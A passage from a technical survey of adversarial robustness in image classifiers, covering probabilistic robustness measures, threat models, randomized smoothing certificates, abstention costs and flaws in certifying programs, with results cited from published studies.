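*gRoMA* (Levy, Yerushalmi and Katz, 2023) extends RoMA from single inputs to whole classes. It draws images of one class, discards those that the network mislabels, scores the rest with RoMA, and averages the scores. It then uses Hoeffding's inequality to bound the probability that this average is far from the true average for the class. A noisy copy of an image passes if the network's score for the class changes by less than 0.07.

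Levy and colleagues tested 100 images per class on a CIFAR-10 network with 93.7% accuracy. Airplanes scored highest, at 99.91%, and cats and ships scored lowest, at 99.52%. This is thin evidence for their conclusion that airplanes are significantly more robust than other classes, because the stated margin of error is 5 percentage points, more than ten times the difference between the highest and lowest scores. The airplane pictures also all showed one model, the Airbus A320-200, which appears in the training data, so they don't represent airplanes in general.

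The margin depends on another assumption of normality. Hoeffding's inequality requires known limits on the individual scores, and Levy and colleagues set these at five standard deviations from the mean. The only certain limits are 0 and 100%. With those limits and 100 images, the inequality gives no useful bound on the chance of exceeding a 5-point margin. Limiting that chance to 1% would take about 1,060 images per class.

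*Harnessing non-adversarial robustness in large language models* (2026) combines results for single inputs without assuming normality. Suppose that s of m randomly drawn inputs have a certificate that at least a share 1 − φ of random perturbations is harmless. Then, with a probability of at least 1 − ψ, a new input with a new random perturbation passes with a probability of at least

(1 − φ) · ( s/m − √( ln(2/ψ) / (2m) ) )

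If 950 of 1,000 inputs have certificates with φ = 1%, and ψ is 5%, the result is about 90%.

### Tower robustness

Mu and Lim propose a single number for the whole distribution, which they call tower robustness. It measures accuracy on noisy inputs. An input is drawn from D, then a random point is drawn from the ball around it, and tower robustness is the probability that the classifier gives that point the input's true label. The name comes from the tower law of probability, which allows averaging within each ball first and then over all inputs.

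To obtain a guarantee, Mu and Lim test each input separately. An exact binomial test decides whether the share of wrong labels in the ball is at most a tolerance t, with an error rate of at most α. If a share P of the inputs passes, then

(1 − t)(P − α)/(1 + α) < tower robustness < 1 − t + tP/(1 − α)

The lower bound depends heavily on t and α. When both are at the default of 0.1, an input can pass with 22 random points without an error, but the bound cannot exceed 74% even if every input passes. When both are 0.01, the bound can reach 97%. Unlike other noise-based scores, which rise when the tester is more lenient, this bound generally rises when the tester is stricter, which removes an incentive to choose easy settings.

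A tester can also make a simpler estimate by drawing one random point from the ball around each test image. If there are 10,000 images and 90% of the points get the right label, the ordinary margin of error is about 0.6 percentage points. The elaborate bounds are more useful for combining different kinds of evidence. If an image has a certificate and is labelled correctly, every point in its ball also gets the right label, so certified accuracy is also a lower bound on tower robustness. A tester can run a verifier first and use random points only for the images it leaves undecided.

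True robust accuracy cannot exceed tower robustness and may be far lower. Mu and Lim count this in favour of their measure. They argue that ruling out every adversarial example is so strict a requirement that the resulting low scores are a poor guide to what happens to the next input. That is reasonable if the next perturbation is random and follows the distribution the measure assumes. *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* (2025) objects that the leading noise-based methods all assume a noise distribution, although the actual one is rarely known in practice. It proposes learning a deliberately unfavourable distribution instead.

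### Why noise misses nearby adversarial examples

Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, measured how rarely random noise causes errors on images that an attack can get misclassified. They looked for a small adversarial perturbation of each image. If they found one, they tried 2,000 random perturbations of that image, with L2 lengths of up to 2, 5 or 10 times that of the adversarial one. The noise columns below give the share of attackable test images for which at least one of the 2,000 caused an error. The first three rows are medians over networks that each separate two classes.

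| Data | Attack succeeds | Noise up to 2× | Noise up to 5× | Noise up to 10× |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 89.96% | 0.17% | 2.57% | 40.57% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 53.01% | 0.09% | 13.35% | 57.43% |
| German traffic signs | 77.00% | 0.36% | 5.1% | 36.07% |
| ImageNet, ResNet50 network | 94.2% | not measured | not measured | 2.5% |

An attacker could change the label of about 90% of the CIFAR-10 images. Yet for 99.83% of those images, 2,000 random perturbations up to twice as long as the attacker's caused no errors. A noise-based score for the attackable images alone would therefore be above 99.8%.

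The reason is geometric. To cross a nearby boundary, a perturbation has to move the image in roughly one particular direction. A random perturbation spreads its length over all directions, so in a space of n dimensions only about 1/√n of its length points the right way. For a CIFAR-10 image, with 3,072 dimensions, that is about one fifty-fifth. Sutton and colleagues prove that if the boundary is flat and noise is uniform in a ball of L2 radius R around x, then

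Pr [ the noise changes the label ] ≤ ½ · (1 − ρ²/R²)^(n/2)

For n = 3,072 and R = 2ρ, this probability is about 10⁻¹⁹². Even at R = 10ρ, it is only about one in ten million. The networks made errors more often than that. At ten times the attack's length, 2,000 perturbations were enough to cause an error on 41% of the attackable CIFAR-10 images. The networks' boundaries are probably not flat, and the attack may have missed nearer adversarial examples, so the formula is a poor guide to exact error rates.

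The effect is similar for the L∞ noise that RoMA uses. If a classifier's score is again a weighted sum of n pixels, with all weights of size m, an attack of radius r shifts the score by r·m·n. Noise that moves each pixel by a random amount between −r and r typically shifts the score by r·m·√(n/3) (one standard deviation). The attack's shift is therefore √(3n) times the noise's, or 96 times for a CIFAR-10 image. If the nearest adversarial example is at a tenth of the radius, the noise would have to produce a shift of 9.6 standard deviations to change the label. This never happens in practice, so the input gets a perfect noise score at r although its ρ is only r/10.

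Adding noise during training doesn't solve the problem either. Sutton and colleagues found that even large random perturbations did little to protect CIFAR-10 networks from attacks and considerably reduced their accuracy. According to *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (2026), earlier work that trained on random perturbations improved robustness to noise but left robustness to attacks near zero. It adds that methods such as CVaR, which trains on the most damaging part of the noise, have also tended to do worse under attack than ordinary adversarial training. In Mu and Lim's comparison of six CIFAR-10 networks, the one trained with CVaR ranked first, with a tower robustness of at least 90.6%, and the adversarially trained network ranked second, with a lower bound just above 80%. Someone choosing between those two networks needs to know whether the perturbations will be random or chosen by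 an attacker.

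## When the attacker chooses the input

Adversarial frequency describes inputs drawn at random from D, which is reasonable for users who mean no harm. An attacker, however, can often choose the input. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (Goodfellow, 2018) points out that this breaks both assumptions behind a random test set. The inputs no longer come from D, because the attacker looks for unusual ones, and they are no longer independent, because an attacker who finds one misclassified input can send it repeatedly. A classifier with an adversarial frequency of 1% can then be wrong on every input the attacker sends.

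### Who supplies the starting input

A threat model is a description of what an attacker wants, knows and can do. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) set out five possible rules for what the attacker may submit and looked for a real system to match each one.

| Starting input | What the attacker may submit | Realistic system |
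|---|---|---|
| Random draw from the data | A version that nobody can tell from the original | None found |
| Random draw from the data | Any version that keeps the content | A filter for pirated broadcasts |
| Attacker's choice | Anything that looks genuine to a person | A camera that watches for banned visitors, with guards nearby |
| Attacker's choice | Anything with a certain content or function | A spam filter or malware detector |
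| Attacker's choice | Anything at all | Face unlock on a stolen phone |

Someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match has to show that match, but the audience will put up with cropping or a wide border. Spammers often make an image from scratch, so there is no original to compare it with. A thief trying to unlock a stolen phone with face recognition can hold anything up to the camera.

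Gilmer and colleagues found no product or service that an attacker could fool only with imperceptible changes. Subtle changes often help an attacker, but one who fails with an imperceptible change can usually make a visible one or start from another input. For example, someone who wants cars to miss a stop sign can knock it over or put a bag on it. Papers often use the stop sign to illustrate a subtler attack, in which the sign is altered so slightly that only a self-driving car misreads it.

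The usual robustness test is closest to the first row of the table. The attacker receives a random test input and may move it by up to r. Gilmer and colleagues found these rules in well over fifty papers, and researchers still use them. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) adopts them as the "established" threat model. The ball is also only a rough model of imperceptible change. Shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel is hard to notice but usually counts as a large change under L2 or L∞. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on deep learning theory, makes the same point about perception. It notes that robust training also takes the worst case only around each input and then averages over inputs from D.

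### What a choice of inputs is worth

Suppose an attacker has k inputs drawn independently from D and needs only one fragile input. All k are robust with probability (1 − q)ᵏ, so the attacker has at least one fragile input with probability

1 − (1 − q)ᵏ

| Attacker's inputs, k | q = 1% | q = 0.1% | q = 0.03% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.1% | 0.03% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 1.0% | 0.3% |
| 100 | 63% | 9.5% | 3.0% |
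| 300 | 95% | 26% | 8.6% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 63% | 26% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 95% |

With 300 random inputs and a q of 1%, the attacker has a 95% chance of drawing at least one that is not robust. The last column uses 0.03% because that is the highest q consistent, at 95% confidence, with a test of 10,000 inputs that finds all of them robust. At that q, an attacker with 10,000 inputs also has a 95% chance. The two percentages match because the tester's bound is the q at which n random inputs are all robust only 5% of the time, whether the tester or the attacker draws them.

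Testing can therefore rule out a fragile input only when the attacker has far fewer inputs than the tester. After n clean tests, the chance that an attacker with k inputs has a fragile one could still be as high as 1 − 0.05^(k/n), at 95% confidence. To keep that chance below 1%, the tester needs about 300 clean inputs for every input the attacker has, or about 3 million against an attacker with 10,000.

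Current classifiers are far from that level. The leading CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench misclassifies at least 26% of images under attack, so an attacker with ten random images has a 95% chance of having at least one that works.

The formula can understate the attacker's chance, because it assumes random inputs. Someone who knows that a classifier is weak on cats will start with cats. In *Hybrid Batch Attacks*, Suya, Chi and colleagues (2019) simulated an attacker who wanted 10 adversarial examples from 100 ImageNet photographs, and found that trying the most promising photographs first cut the number of queries to the classifier by more than 70%. The formula can also overstate the chance, because an attacker who has a fragile input may still fail to find its adversarial example, and because 100 near-copies of one photograph give the attacker little more chance than one.

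If the attacker may submit anything, the formula no longer applies, because D doesn't limit the choice. Even if q is zero, the attacker can submit an input from a region where D produces none. Any input that the classifier mislabels will work, however far it is from a boundary, so the attacker doesn't need a fragile one.

### Ordinary errors help attackers too

An attacker who wants a wrong label has no reason to care whether it comes from a tiny change to the input or an ordinary mistake. In the simplest case, which Gilmer and colleagues call a "test set attack", the attacker changes nothing and hopes the classifier gets the input wrong. The same formula gives the chance of success, with the ordinary error rate in place of q.

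Many defences against small changes help this attacker, because they raise the error rate on unaltered inputs. Suppose an ordinary CIFAR-10 network labels 98% of unaltered images correctly but has 0% robust accuracy at an L∞ radius of 8/255. The RobustBench leader labels 93.68% correctly and has a robust accuracy of 73.71%. The table shows the chance that at least one of the attacker's images produces an error.

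| Attacker | Ordinary network | RobustBench leader |
|---|---|---|
| One image, changes up to 8/255 | 100% | 26% |
| Ten images, changes up to 8/255 | 100% | 95% |
| One image, no changes | 2% | 6% |
| Ten images, no changes | 18% | 48% |

The robust network helps greatly against an attacker who has one image and can alter it. When the attacker has ten images to choose from, the network helps very little if the attacker can alter them, and makes security worse if the attacker can't.

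Gilmer and colleagues conclude that we should assume a system becomes less secure when its ordinary error rate rises. Goodfellow disagrees in the same paper. He thinks the number of errors matters less for security than whether they are easy to find, whether they repeat and whether other classifiers share them. Which view is right depends on the attacker. If the attacker can only try inputs, the error rate determines how hard an error is to find, and a rate of 6.32% means about 16 tries on average. An attacker who can compute gradients can find errors easily even when they are very rare. Gilmer and colleagues cite their earlier experiment on an artificial dataset, in which an attacker could reliably find errors even though the classifier was wrong on fewer than one random input in 100 million.

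Goodfellow proposes choosing between classifiers by estimating how often attackers will turn up. If a share a of all inputs comes from attackers, the robust network makes fewer errors when

a × (accuracy gained under attack) > (1 − a) × (accuracy lost without attack)

In the example above, the gain is 73.71 points and the loss is 4.32, so the robust network is better if attackers send more than 5.5% of the inputs. For an ImageNet defence from 2018, Goodfellow put the break-even share at 7.1%. Both figures are too low if a stronger attack would reduce the robust network's accuracy. But they may be too high because a more vulnerable classifier may attract more attacks, as Goodfellow notes.

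Natural errors already count as a security matter in biometric login. The standard measure is the false match rate, the share of attempts in which the system accepts a stranger. FIDO Alliance's *Biometrics Requirements* (2025), a set of certification rules, uses the term "zero-effort impostor" for a stranger who does not attempt a disguise. Biometric Update's *Biometric authentication accuracy bar rises assurance levels evolve in NIST guidance* describes a revision of US government guidance that lowered the permitted false match rate from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000.

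### Attackers on deployed systems

Recent studies of malware and phishing detectors use threat models closer to the attacker's actual position. Gmail uses a neural network called Magika to recognise an attachment's file type and send the attachment to the right malware scanner. In *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025) fooled Magika in 90% of cases by changing 13 bytes of a malicious file. They report the number of bytes as a measure of difficulty, but they don't think it limits a real attacker. Malware only has to keep working after the change, and nobody looks at its bytes, whereas an altered photograph of a cat is an adversarial example only if people still see a cat.

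Nasr and colleagues also developed a defence, which Gmail now uses. Even an attacker with ample resources who could change 50 bytes succeeded against it only 20% of the time. This makes any single file much less likely to get past Magika, but if successes were independent, an attacker with 14 different files would still have a 96% chance of getting at least one past it. Nasr and colleagues aim to make Magika hard enough to attack that it is no longer the weakest part of the system, and they don't claim to have stopped every attack.

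In *Robustness, Cost, and Attack-Surface Concentration in Phishing Detection*, Allagan, Elbakary and colleagues (2026) rated changes to a phishing site by how long they would take, from a day to several weeks, rather than by distance. Their four detectors were 92.7% to 96.5% accurate, but about 31% of the phishing pages they caught would have escaped after a single change of the quickest kind. The detectors also missed between 5% and 10% of unaltered phishing pages. The typical time needed to escape was the same for all four, and Allagan and colleagues argue that a better classifier can't increase that time much while the features it relies on remain quick to alter.

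The phishing study still starts from pages sampled from a dataset, so its 31% is a kind of q. An attacker with eight independent pages would have a 95% chance that at least one needs only a single easy change. Real phishing pages are probably less independent, since one attacker may build many of them the same way.

Real attackers may also be less sophisticated than the ones in the usual test. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) compared research on attacks with practice and found abundant evidence that actual attackers rely on simple tactics. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes a similar case for systems that detect network intrusions. Outsiders can't see such a system's gradients or freely test inputs on it, so simple changes made blindly are a more realistic threat. The usual test therefore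 tends to overestimate attackers' ability to compute attacks while underestimating the range of inputs they can submit.

### Attackers with few inputs

Some attackers have only one starting input. The pirate has to stream a particular match, and a banned visitor has only one face. In that case k is 1, and the chance that the input is fragile is q, provided the input is typical of D.

But q has to refer to the changes the attacker can make, and the pirate doesn't need to keep them small. Gilmer and colleagues tested the best MNIST defence of the time, designed for an L∞ radius of 0.3. Its robust accuracy was 0% when changes could be any size as long as the digit stayed readable.

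The defender may also face many attackers with one input each. If 1,000 people each try to post one forbidden picture and q is 1%, about ten of the pictures will be fragile. If a group of ten banned visitors needs to get only one person inside, k is 10.

Limits on attempts reduce k more directly. Gilmer and colleagues suggest that a social network might ban people the first time they try to upload a prohibited image. The FIDO Alliance's certification rules include a rate limit. At a false match rate of 1 in 10,000, a phone that allows five attempts would have about a 0.05% chance of accepting at least one of five random strangers. If there were no limit and 30,000 strangers tried, the chance would be 95%. When k × q is small, the attacker's chance of success is close to k × q, so allowing a tenth as many attempts lowers it about as much as a tenfold reduction in the error rate.

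However, a limit on attempts counts only the inputs that reach the system. An attacker with a copy of the classifier can try any number of inputs in private and submit only one that works. When Nasr and colleagues did their study, Gmail's version of Magika was identical to one that Google had published. Even without an exact copy, an attacker may succeed by testing inputs on a similar classifier, because adversarial examples that work on one classifier often work on others. A limit on attempts therefore works best when the classifier is secret and hard to imitate, and when attackers can't easily open new accounts.

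### What the usual test is good for

In the 2018 lecture, Goodfellow calls the small ball a "toy game" for basic research, and he never offered it as a model of real attacks. He uses it because judging a classifier on arbitrary images would require people to label every one. An image very close to a labelled photograph almost certainly has the same label, so researchers can test the classifier on it automatically. On this view, the ball should be as large as possible without changing the true label, whether or not people can see the change.

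This is a good defence of the research, but it doesn't justify using the results as evidence of security. Goodfellow had hoped that a simple solution to the toy game would also work on inputs outside the ball. By 2018 the best methods trained classifiers directly for the test, and Goodfellow reported that the resulting robustness did not extend beyond it.

Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, describe robustness in the ball around a test input as necessary but not sufficient for security. They also value it as a problem defined clearly enough to show whether defences are improving, and warn that a field that can't solve it has little hope of solving vaguer ones. Language models lack such a benchmark. For image classifiers, it makes sense to limit how much an attacker can change a given image, because swapping a cat photograph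 for a dog photograph is not an attack. A harmful answer from a language model is a failure whatever the prompt, so researchers almost always let the attacker submit any prompt.

If security requires robustness in the ball, failing the test is evidence that a classifier is insecure, even though passing proves little. An attacker who can make every change in the ball will succeed at least as often as the attacker in the test. But some real attackers can't make all those changes. Someone in a disguise can't set individual pixels in a camera's image, and an attacker can't freely alter each of an intrusion detector's measurements, because they depend on one another. For these systems, a poor score in the usual test may overstate the danger.

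A certificate rules out successful attacks within the ball, but a real attacker may not be confined to it. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security*, stress that an attacker needs only one adversarial example that works, while the defender ideally has to stop them all. They accept in principle that partial protection is better than none, but expect users who hear the word "guarantee" to neglect other defences. The paper does not measure how often this happens.

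## Checking each input as it arrives

Robustness results from a test set mislead when the classifier later receives different inputs. A system can avoid this problem by computing a certificate for each new input as it arrives. The certificate applies to that input whether it came from D or from an attacker, so nobody has to infer anything from test inputs. This is the strongest reply to the criticism of pointwise results, because although each certificate covers only one input, that input is the one being classified.

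Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz (2021), in *Availability Attacks Against Neural Network Certifiers Based on Backdoors*, use the term "online certification" for checking each input as it arrives. Offline certification estimates, before deployment, what share of inputs will be robust, and the estimate can become useless if the inputs change. An online certificate doesn't depend on that estimate. Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023), in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, add that certificates offer a way out of the cycle of defences that last only until someone finds a stronger attack, but concede that few deployed systems use them.

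Complete verifiers are too slow to certify inputs as they arrive, even on small networks. For large networks, the usual method is randomized smoothing.

### How randomized smoothing works

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, gave the method its standard form. It turns any classifier f, called the base classifier, into a new one, g, called the smoothed classifier. The label that g gives to x is the one that f gives most often to noisy copies of x. The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, independently for each pixel value. To certify an input, the system goes through five steps:

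1. It makes a few noisy copies of x, such as 100, runs f on each, and notes the most common label.
2. It makes many fresh copies, such as 100,000, and counts how many get that label. Reusing the first copies would bias the count upwards.
3. From the count, it calculates a lower bound, p, on the label's true share of the vote. The bound has a small chance α of being too high, such as 0.1%.
4. If p is 50% or less, the system abstains.
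5. Otherwise, it returns the label and a certified L2 radius of σΦ⁻¹(p).

Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. About 90% of the distribution lies below 1.28, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) ≈ 1.28. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, the certified radius is

0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64

About 90,300 of 100,000 copies must receive the label to give a lower bound of 0.9. Within a radius of 0.64, an attacker could change one pixel value by 163 steps out of 255, or 1,000 values by about 5 steps each.

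The proof considers how quickly the label's share of the vote can fall. If an attacker moves x by a distance d, the noisy copies come from the same bell curve with its centre shifted by d. The old and new curves overlap, and f treats a given noisy image the same way whichever curve it came from. The share falls fastest if f has a flat boundary at right angles to the attacker's move. Even then it is at least

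Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ )

In the example, moving the input by 0.3 leaves the label with at least 75% of the vote. At 0.64 that lower bound falls to 50%, so another label could win. The proof assumes nothing about f, so it works for networks far too large for a verifier to handle. Cohen and colleagues also proved that knowing p alone is not enough to guarantee a larger radius.

The certificate for g is consistent with the finding by Sutton and colleagues that random noise almost never reveals nearby adversarial examples, because their finding concerns f. Noise with σ = 0.5 typically moves a CIFAR-10 image by an L2 distance of about 28, more than 40 times the certified radius, so a small region of wrong labels near x has little effect on the vote. The base classifier may still be fragile at x, so the system has to return the label from g.

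Step 3 uses the same binomial calculation as a bound from a random test set, but here the system generates the noise itself, so the noise distribution is known. The 0.1% chance of error applies to each input separately, however unusual the input is. An attacker who resubmits the same input gets another chance of an error each time.

More copies increase the radius slowly. If every copy gets the same label, then with σ = 0.5 and α = 0.1% the radius is:

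| Noisy copies | Largest radius the system can certify |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 1.23 |
| 10,000 | 1.60 |
| 100,000 | 1.91 |

More noise also increases the radius, but it makes the image harder to recognise. Cohen and colleagues trained their base classifiers on noisy images to reduce this problem. On ImageNet, they got these results with the best σ for each radius:

| L2 radius | Accuracy without an attack | Certified accuracy | σ |
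|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67% | 49% | 0.25 |
| 1.0 | 57% | 37% | 0.5 |
| 2.0 | 57% | 19% | 0.5 |
| 3.0 | 44% | 12% | 1 |

The radius is also measured in L2 distance, and Cullen and colleagues warn that it may cover much less when an attacker uses another distance. An L2 radius of 0.64 guarantees an L∞ radius of only about 3/255 for a CIFAR-10 image and less than 0.5/255 for an ImageNet image of 224 by 224 pixels.

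### Answer or abstain

To use certificates online, the operator chooses a radius r that covers the changes an attacker might make. For each input, the system returns the label if the certified radius is larger than r. Otherwise it abstains.

The received input, x′, may already be an altered version of an original, x, that the system never sees. If the attacker moved x by at most r to reach x′, then x is within r of x′, because distance is the same in both directions. A certificate around x′ shows that every input within r of x′, including x, gets the same label. The system therefore gives either the label x would have received or no label.

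Some changes are not symmetric. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) gives the example of an attacker who can insert words into a text. Getting back to the original requires deleting words, so the certificate around the received text must cover deletions.

The rule also makes the system abstain on some inputs whose labels the attacker couldn't have changed. Suppose r is 0.5 and an original has a certified radius of 0.7. An attacker who moves it by 0.4 can't change its label, but the radius at the new position may be as low as 0.3, and the system would then abstain. Only originals with a radius above 2r are sure to get an answer under attack. In the ImageNet results above, those are the 37% of images certified correctly at 1.0. Without the check, a smoothed classifier would label at least 49% correctly under any attack of up to 0.5, but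 its users wouldn't know which answers to trust.

### Stable but possibly wrong

A certificate shows that a label is stable, but a stable label can be wrong. Cullen and colleagues state this as Theorem 1 of their 2025 paper at the machine learning conference ICML. Since correct and incorrect labels can both have certificates, finding one at x doesn't show whether someone has attacked x.

Cullen and colleagues give the example of a classifier that ignores its input and returns one fixed label with probability 0.75. With σ = 0.5, smoothing certifies that label at every input with a radius of about 0.34, but on CIFAR-10 the label would be wrong for 90% of images. An adversarial example can also have a certificate if the attacker has pushed it far enough past the decision boundary. They conclude that certified guarantees "may provide more security theater than actual security", especially for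 users who miss these details.

Their theorem is correct, and the problem is common in practice. In one ImageNet experiment by Zargarbashi and colleagues, smoothing certified 70.06% of images at an L2 radius of 0.14, but only 56.08% were both certified and correctly labelled, so about one in five certified labels was wrong even though the images had not been attacked.

But the theorem leaves out what the certificate does establish when the attacker's change is limited. If the system returns a label for x′ after a valid check at radius r, there are four possibilities:

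| How g labels the original | Change of at most r | Larger change |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly | The returned label is correct | No guarantee |
| Incorrectly | The same wrong label | No guarantee |

If g labels the original correctly and the change stays within r, the returned label is the original's true label. For originals drawn from D, an attacker limited to r therefore can't push the share of wrong answers above g's error rate on unchanged inputs, a guarantee that an ordinary network lacks.

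Cullen and colleagues accept that the label stays constant if the attacker is limited to the certified radius. They object that the certificate does not show whether the attacker stayed within that radius or whether the original label was right. An attacker who chooses the original input can start from one that g already misclassifies. The operator therefore needs separate evidence about accuracy and about what attackers can do.

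Their concern about misunderstanding is also justified, because even specialists misunderstand the check. A successful check guarantees only that no manipulation within r changed the label, but Lorenz and colleagues write that it guarantees that nobody manipulated the input.

Cullen and colleagues also argue that certificates can help attackers, because a certified radius narrows the search by showing where there are no adversarial examples. They recommend giving certificates only to people with trusted access to the model. A system can follow this advice and still use the check if it returns the label or an abstention and keeps the radius private.

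### What abstention costs

When the system abstains, a fallback has to handle the input. Lorenz and colleagues note that the fallback may need extra computing time or a human operator, and may fail to produce an answer. In the ImageNet experiment, about 30% of images had no certificate at a radius of 0.14. A service that received a million such images a day would send about 300,000 to the fallback. If a person spent ten seconds on each, that would take more than 800 hours of work a day.

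A spam filter can put a doubtful email in a separate folder, but a car detecting obstacles can't wait for a person to check. Attackers can also craft inputs that make a system abstain, so the fallback must handle more abstentions than normally occur.

How often a system abstains depends heavily on the noise. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) compared two kinds of noise on a detector of network attacks. Ordinary smoothing adds noise to every measurement of the traffic, including some, such as server response times, that the method treats as outside the attacker's direct control. With this noise, the system abstained on 68% of samples from one dataset. Noise fitted to what an attacker can change reduced this to 8% and raised certified accuracy by 72 percentage points. However, the guarantee is narrower, because it covers only changes to the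 measurements that the method treats as under the attacker's direct control. Fitting the noise also doesn't make a poor classifier accurate. On another dataset, the smoothed classifier was right only 30–42% of the time, so certified accuracy stayed low.

Published abstention rates may refer to a weaker check. Cohen and colleagues describe a fast mode that returns g's label without a radius and abstains only if the vote is too close to determine that label. On ImageNet with σ = 0.25, it abstained on 12% of images when it used 100 noisy copies of each, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000. These rates cover only finding g's label for the received input, so they don't show how often the system could certify that label at a useful radius.

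An evaluation must count abstentions, because a system that always abstains never gives a wrong label. *Robust Privacy* (2026) warns that leaving them out would overstate the certified guarantee. The same paper turns abstention off when it measures resistance to certain attacks, so that an attack cannot fail only because the classifier refused to answer. A useful report therefore gives the shares of inputs with a correct certified label, a wrong certified label and no answer. In the ImageNet experiment, these were 56%, 14% and 30%.

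### When the certifying program is wrong

Everything so far assumes that the program issues only valid certificates. Tobler and colleagues tested a published program that certifies a label from the network's scores and a bound on how fast those scores can change as the input changes. They trained an ordinary MNIST network and rescaled the weights in two layers so that the effects cancelled out. This left the network about as fragile as before, but a bug made the program calculate a bound that was far too small. The program reported that 98.42% of test images were correctly labelled and robust at an L2 radius of 1.58. Tobler and colleagues found adversarial examples within that radius for 8,682 of the certified images.

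A separate bug caused the program to certify, at any radius, any input for which all the network's scores were equal. Such an input is on the boundary between labels, so its true radius is zero. Rounding errors caused other false certificates. Tobler and colleagues wrote a replacement and proved with the program verifier Dafny that its code meets its specification. The replacement uses exact fractions to avoid these rounding errors, but some floating-point issues remain outside the verified part.

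Randomized smoothing also has a rounding problem. Its proof relies on the overlap between noisy copies of neighbouring images. *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic* (Voráček and Hein, 2022) shows that this overlap can almost disappear on a computer, because adding noise to a stored number can produce only certain rounded results. A specially built classifier can use these results to identify which image the noise was added to. In the paper's simplest example, smoothing certified a radius of 1.26 even though an input with another label was only about 0.8 away.

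Voráček and Hein also proved that a classifier could get 100% certified accuracy at a radius of 3 on 1,000 images from a two-class version of CIFAR-10, even though every image had an adversarial example within 1. A dishonest company could use this to fake certificates on a known test set. The false certificates would not extend to new images, so an inspector could expose the trick by testing a secret sample. Voráček and Hein offer a corrected method that adds almost no computation for images. On the ordinary classifiers they tested, it gave nearly the same certificates as the usual method, so the danger seems to come mainly from deliberate abuse.

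Operators can test a certifier by attacking inputs that it has approved. As *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* notes, a single counterexample within the radius refutes a certificate, whereas a robust accuracy of 70% already allows for failures. Smoothing permits a wrong certificate in one case in a thousand, so one counterexample might be such a case, but several would point to a fault in the program.

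### Cheaper certificates

Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds to certify one ImageNet image using 100,000 noisy copies. At that speed, certifying the 50,000 images in the ImageNet validation set would take 64 days. Mangal and colleagues report that researchers typically use only 1% of those images. Newer hardware is faster, and many processors can share the copies, but the system still has to run the network thousands of times for each input.

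Several methods from 2026 reduce this computation. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder et al., 2026) replaces the sampling of noisy images with calculations on the network's output probabilities. This cuts the computation per input by a factor of nearly ten, and by up to 494 on small devices such as the Raspberry Pi. *RRISE* (Park and Joe-Wong, 2026) trains a second network to predict the vote. A single run of this network replaces up to 10,000 runs of the base classifier, and certified accuracy stays within 0.84 percentage points. The method needs about 100,000 inputs before it saves more computation than its preparation uses. Networks designed to limit how fast their scores change can certify an input in a single run, but this approach doesn't work with an arbitrary existing classifier.

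ProxC, which Zargarbashi and colleagues proposed in November 2026, saves time by weakening the guarantee. It replaces the certificate with a cheap test that occasionally approves an input it shouldn't:

1. Before deployment, the developer collects a few hundred unlabelled inputs from the distribution expected in use, and runs the full smoothing certificate on each.
2. The developer adds noise to each input once and records the network's confidence in its label.
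3. The developer sets a confidence threshold that few of the uncertified inputs pass.
4. In use, the system finds the label by a majority vote over 50 noisy copies. It then runs one more copy, and approves the label if the network's confidence in it exceeds the threshold.

The developer also chooses α, here the permitted rate of false approvals. The threshold has to be stricter than α alone would require, because an attacker can alter an input to make approval more likely. By the smoothing formula with σ = 0.5 and r = 0.14, an attack can raise a false-approval rate of 2.7% on unaltered inputs to at most 5%. So for α = 5% and 500 calibration inputs, at most 12 uncertified ones may pass the threshold.

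On ImageNet with these settings, the results were:

| Method | Images approved | Approved and correct | Network runs per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full smoothing | 70.06% | 56.08% | 2,000 |
| ProxC | 56.11% | 48.53% | 51 |

ProxC needed about a fortieth as many runs as full smoothing and approved four-fifths as many images. The gap widens at larger radii. At r = 0.5, full smoothing certified 54.65% of images and ProxC approved 29.01%. At 0.75, full smoothing certified 45.54%, while ProxC could not meet its error limit and approved nothing.

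### What ProxC no longer promises

ProxC's guarantee is marginal, meaning that it holds on average over inputs, calibration sets and random noise. Suppose an attacker makes the most damaging change within r to an original input drawn from the same distribution as the calibration inputs. The probability that the label changes and the system still approves it is at most 5%.

ProxC's guarantee doesn't limit the chance of a false approval for any single input, so a particular input could get one every time. The guarantee would still hold if an attacker could always succeed on 5% of inputs and never on the others. With full smoothing at α = 0.1%, by contrast, any input that isn't robust at r has at most a 0.1% chance of getting a false certificate.

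The 5% limit is a share of all inputs, including those on which the system abstains, so more than 5% of its approvals could be false. If the system approves 56% of inputs, up to 8.9% of its approvals could be false. If it approves 29%, as at r = 0.5, up to 17% could be.

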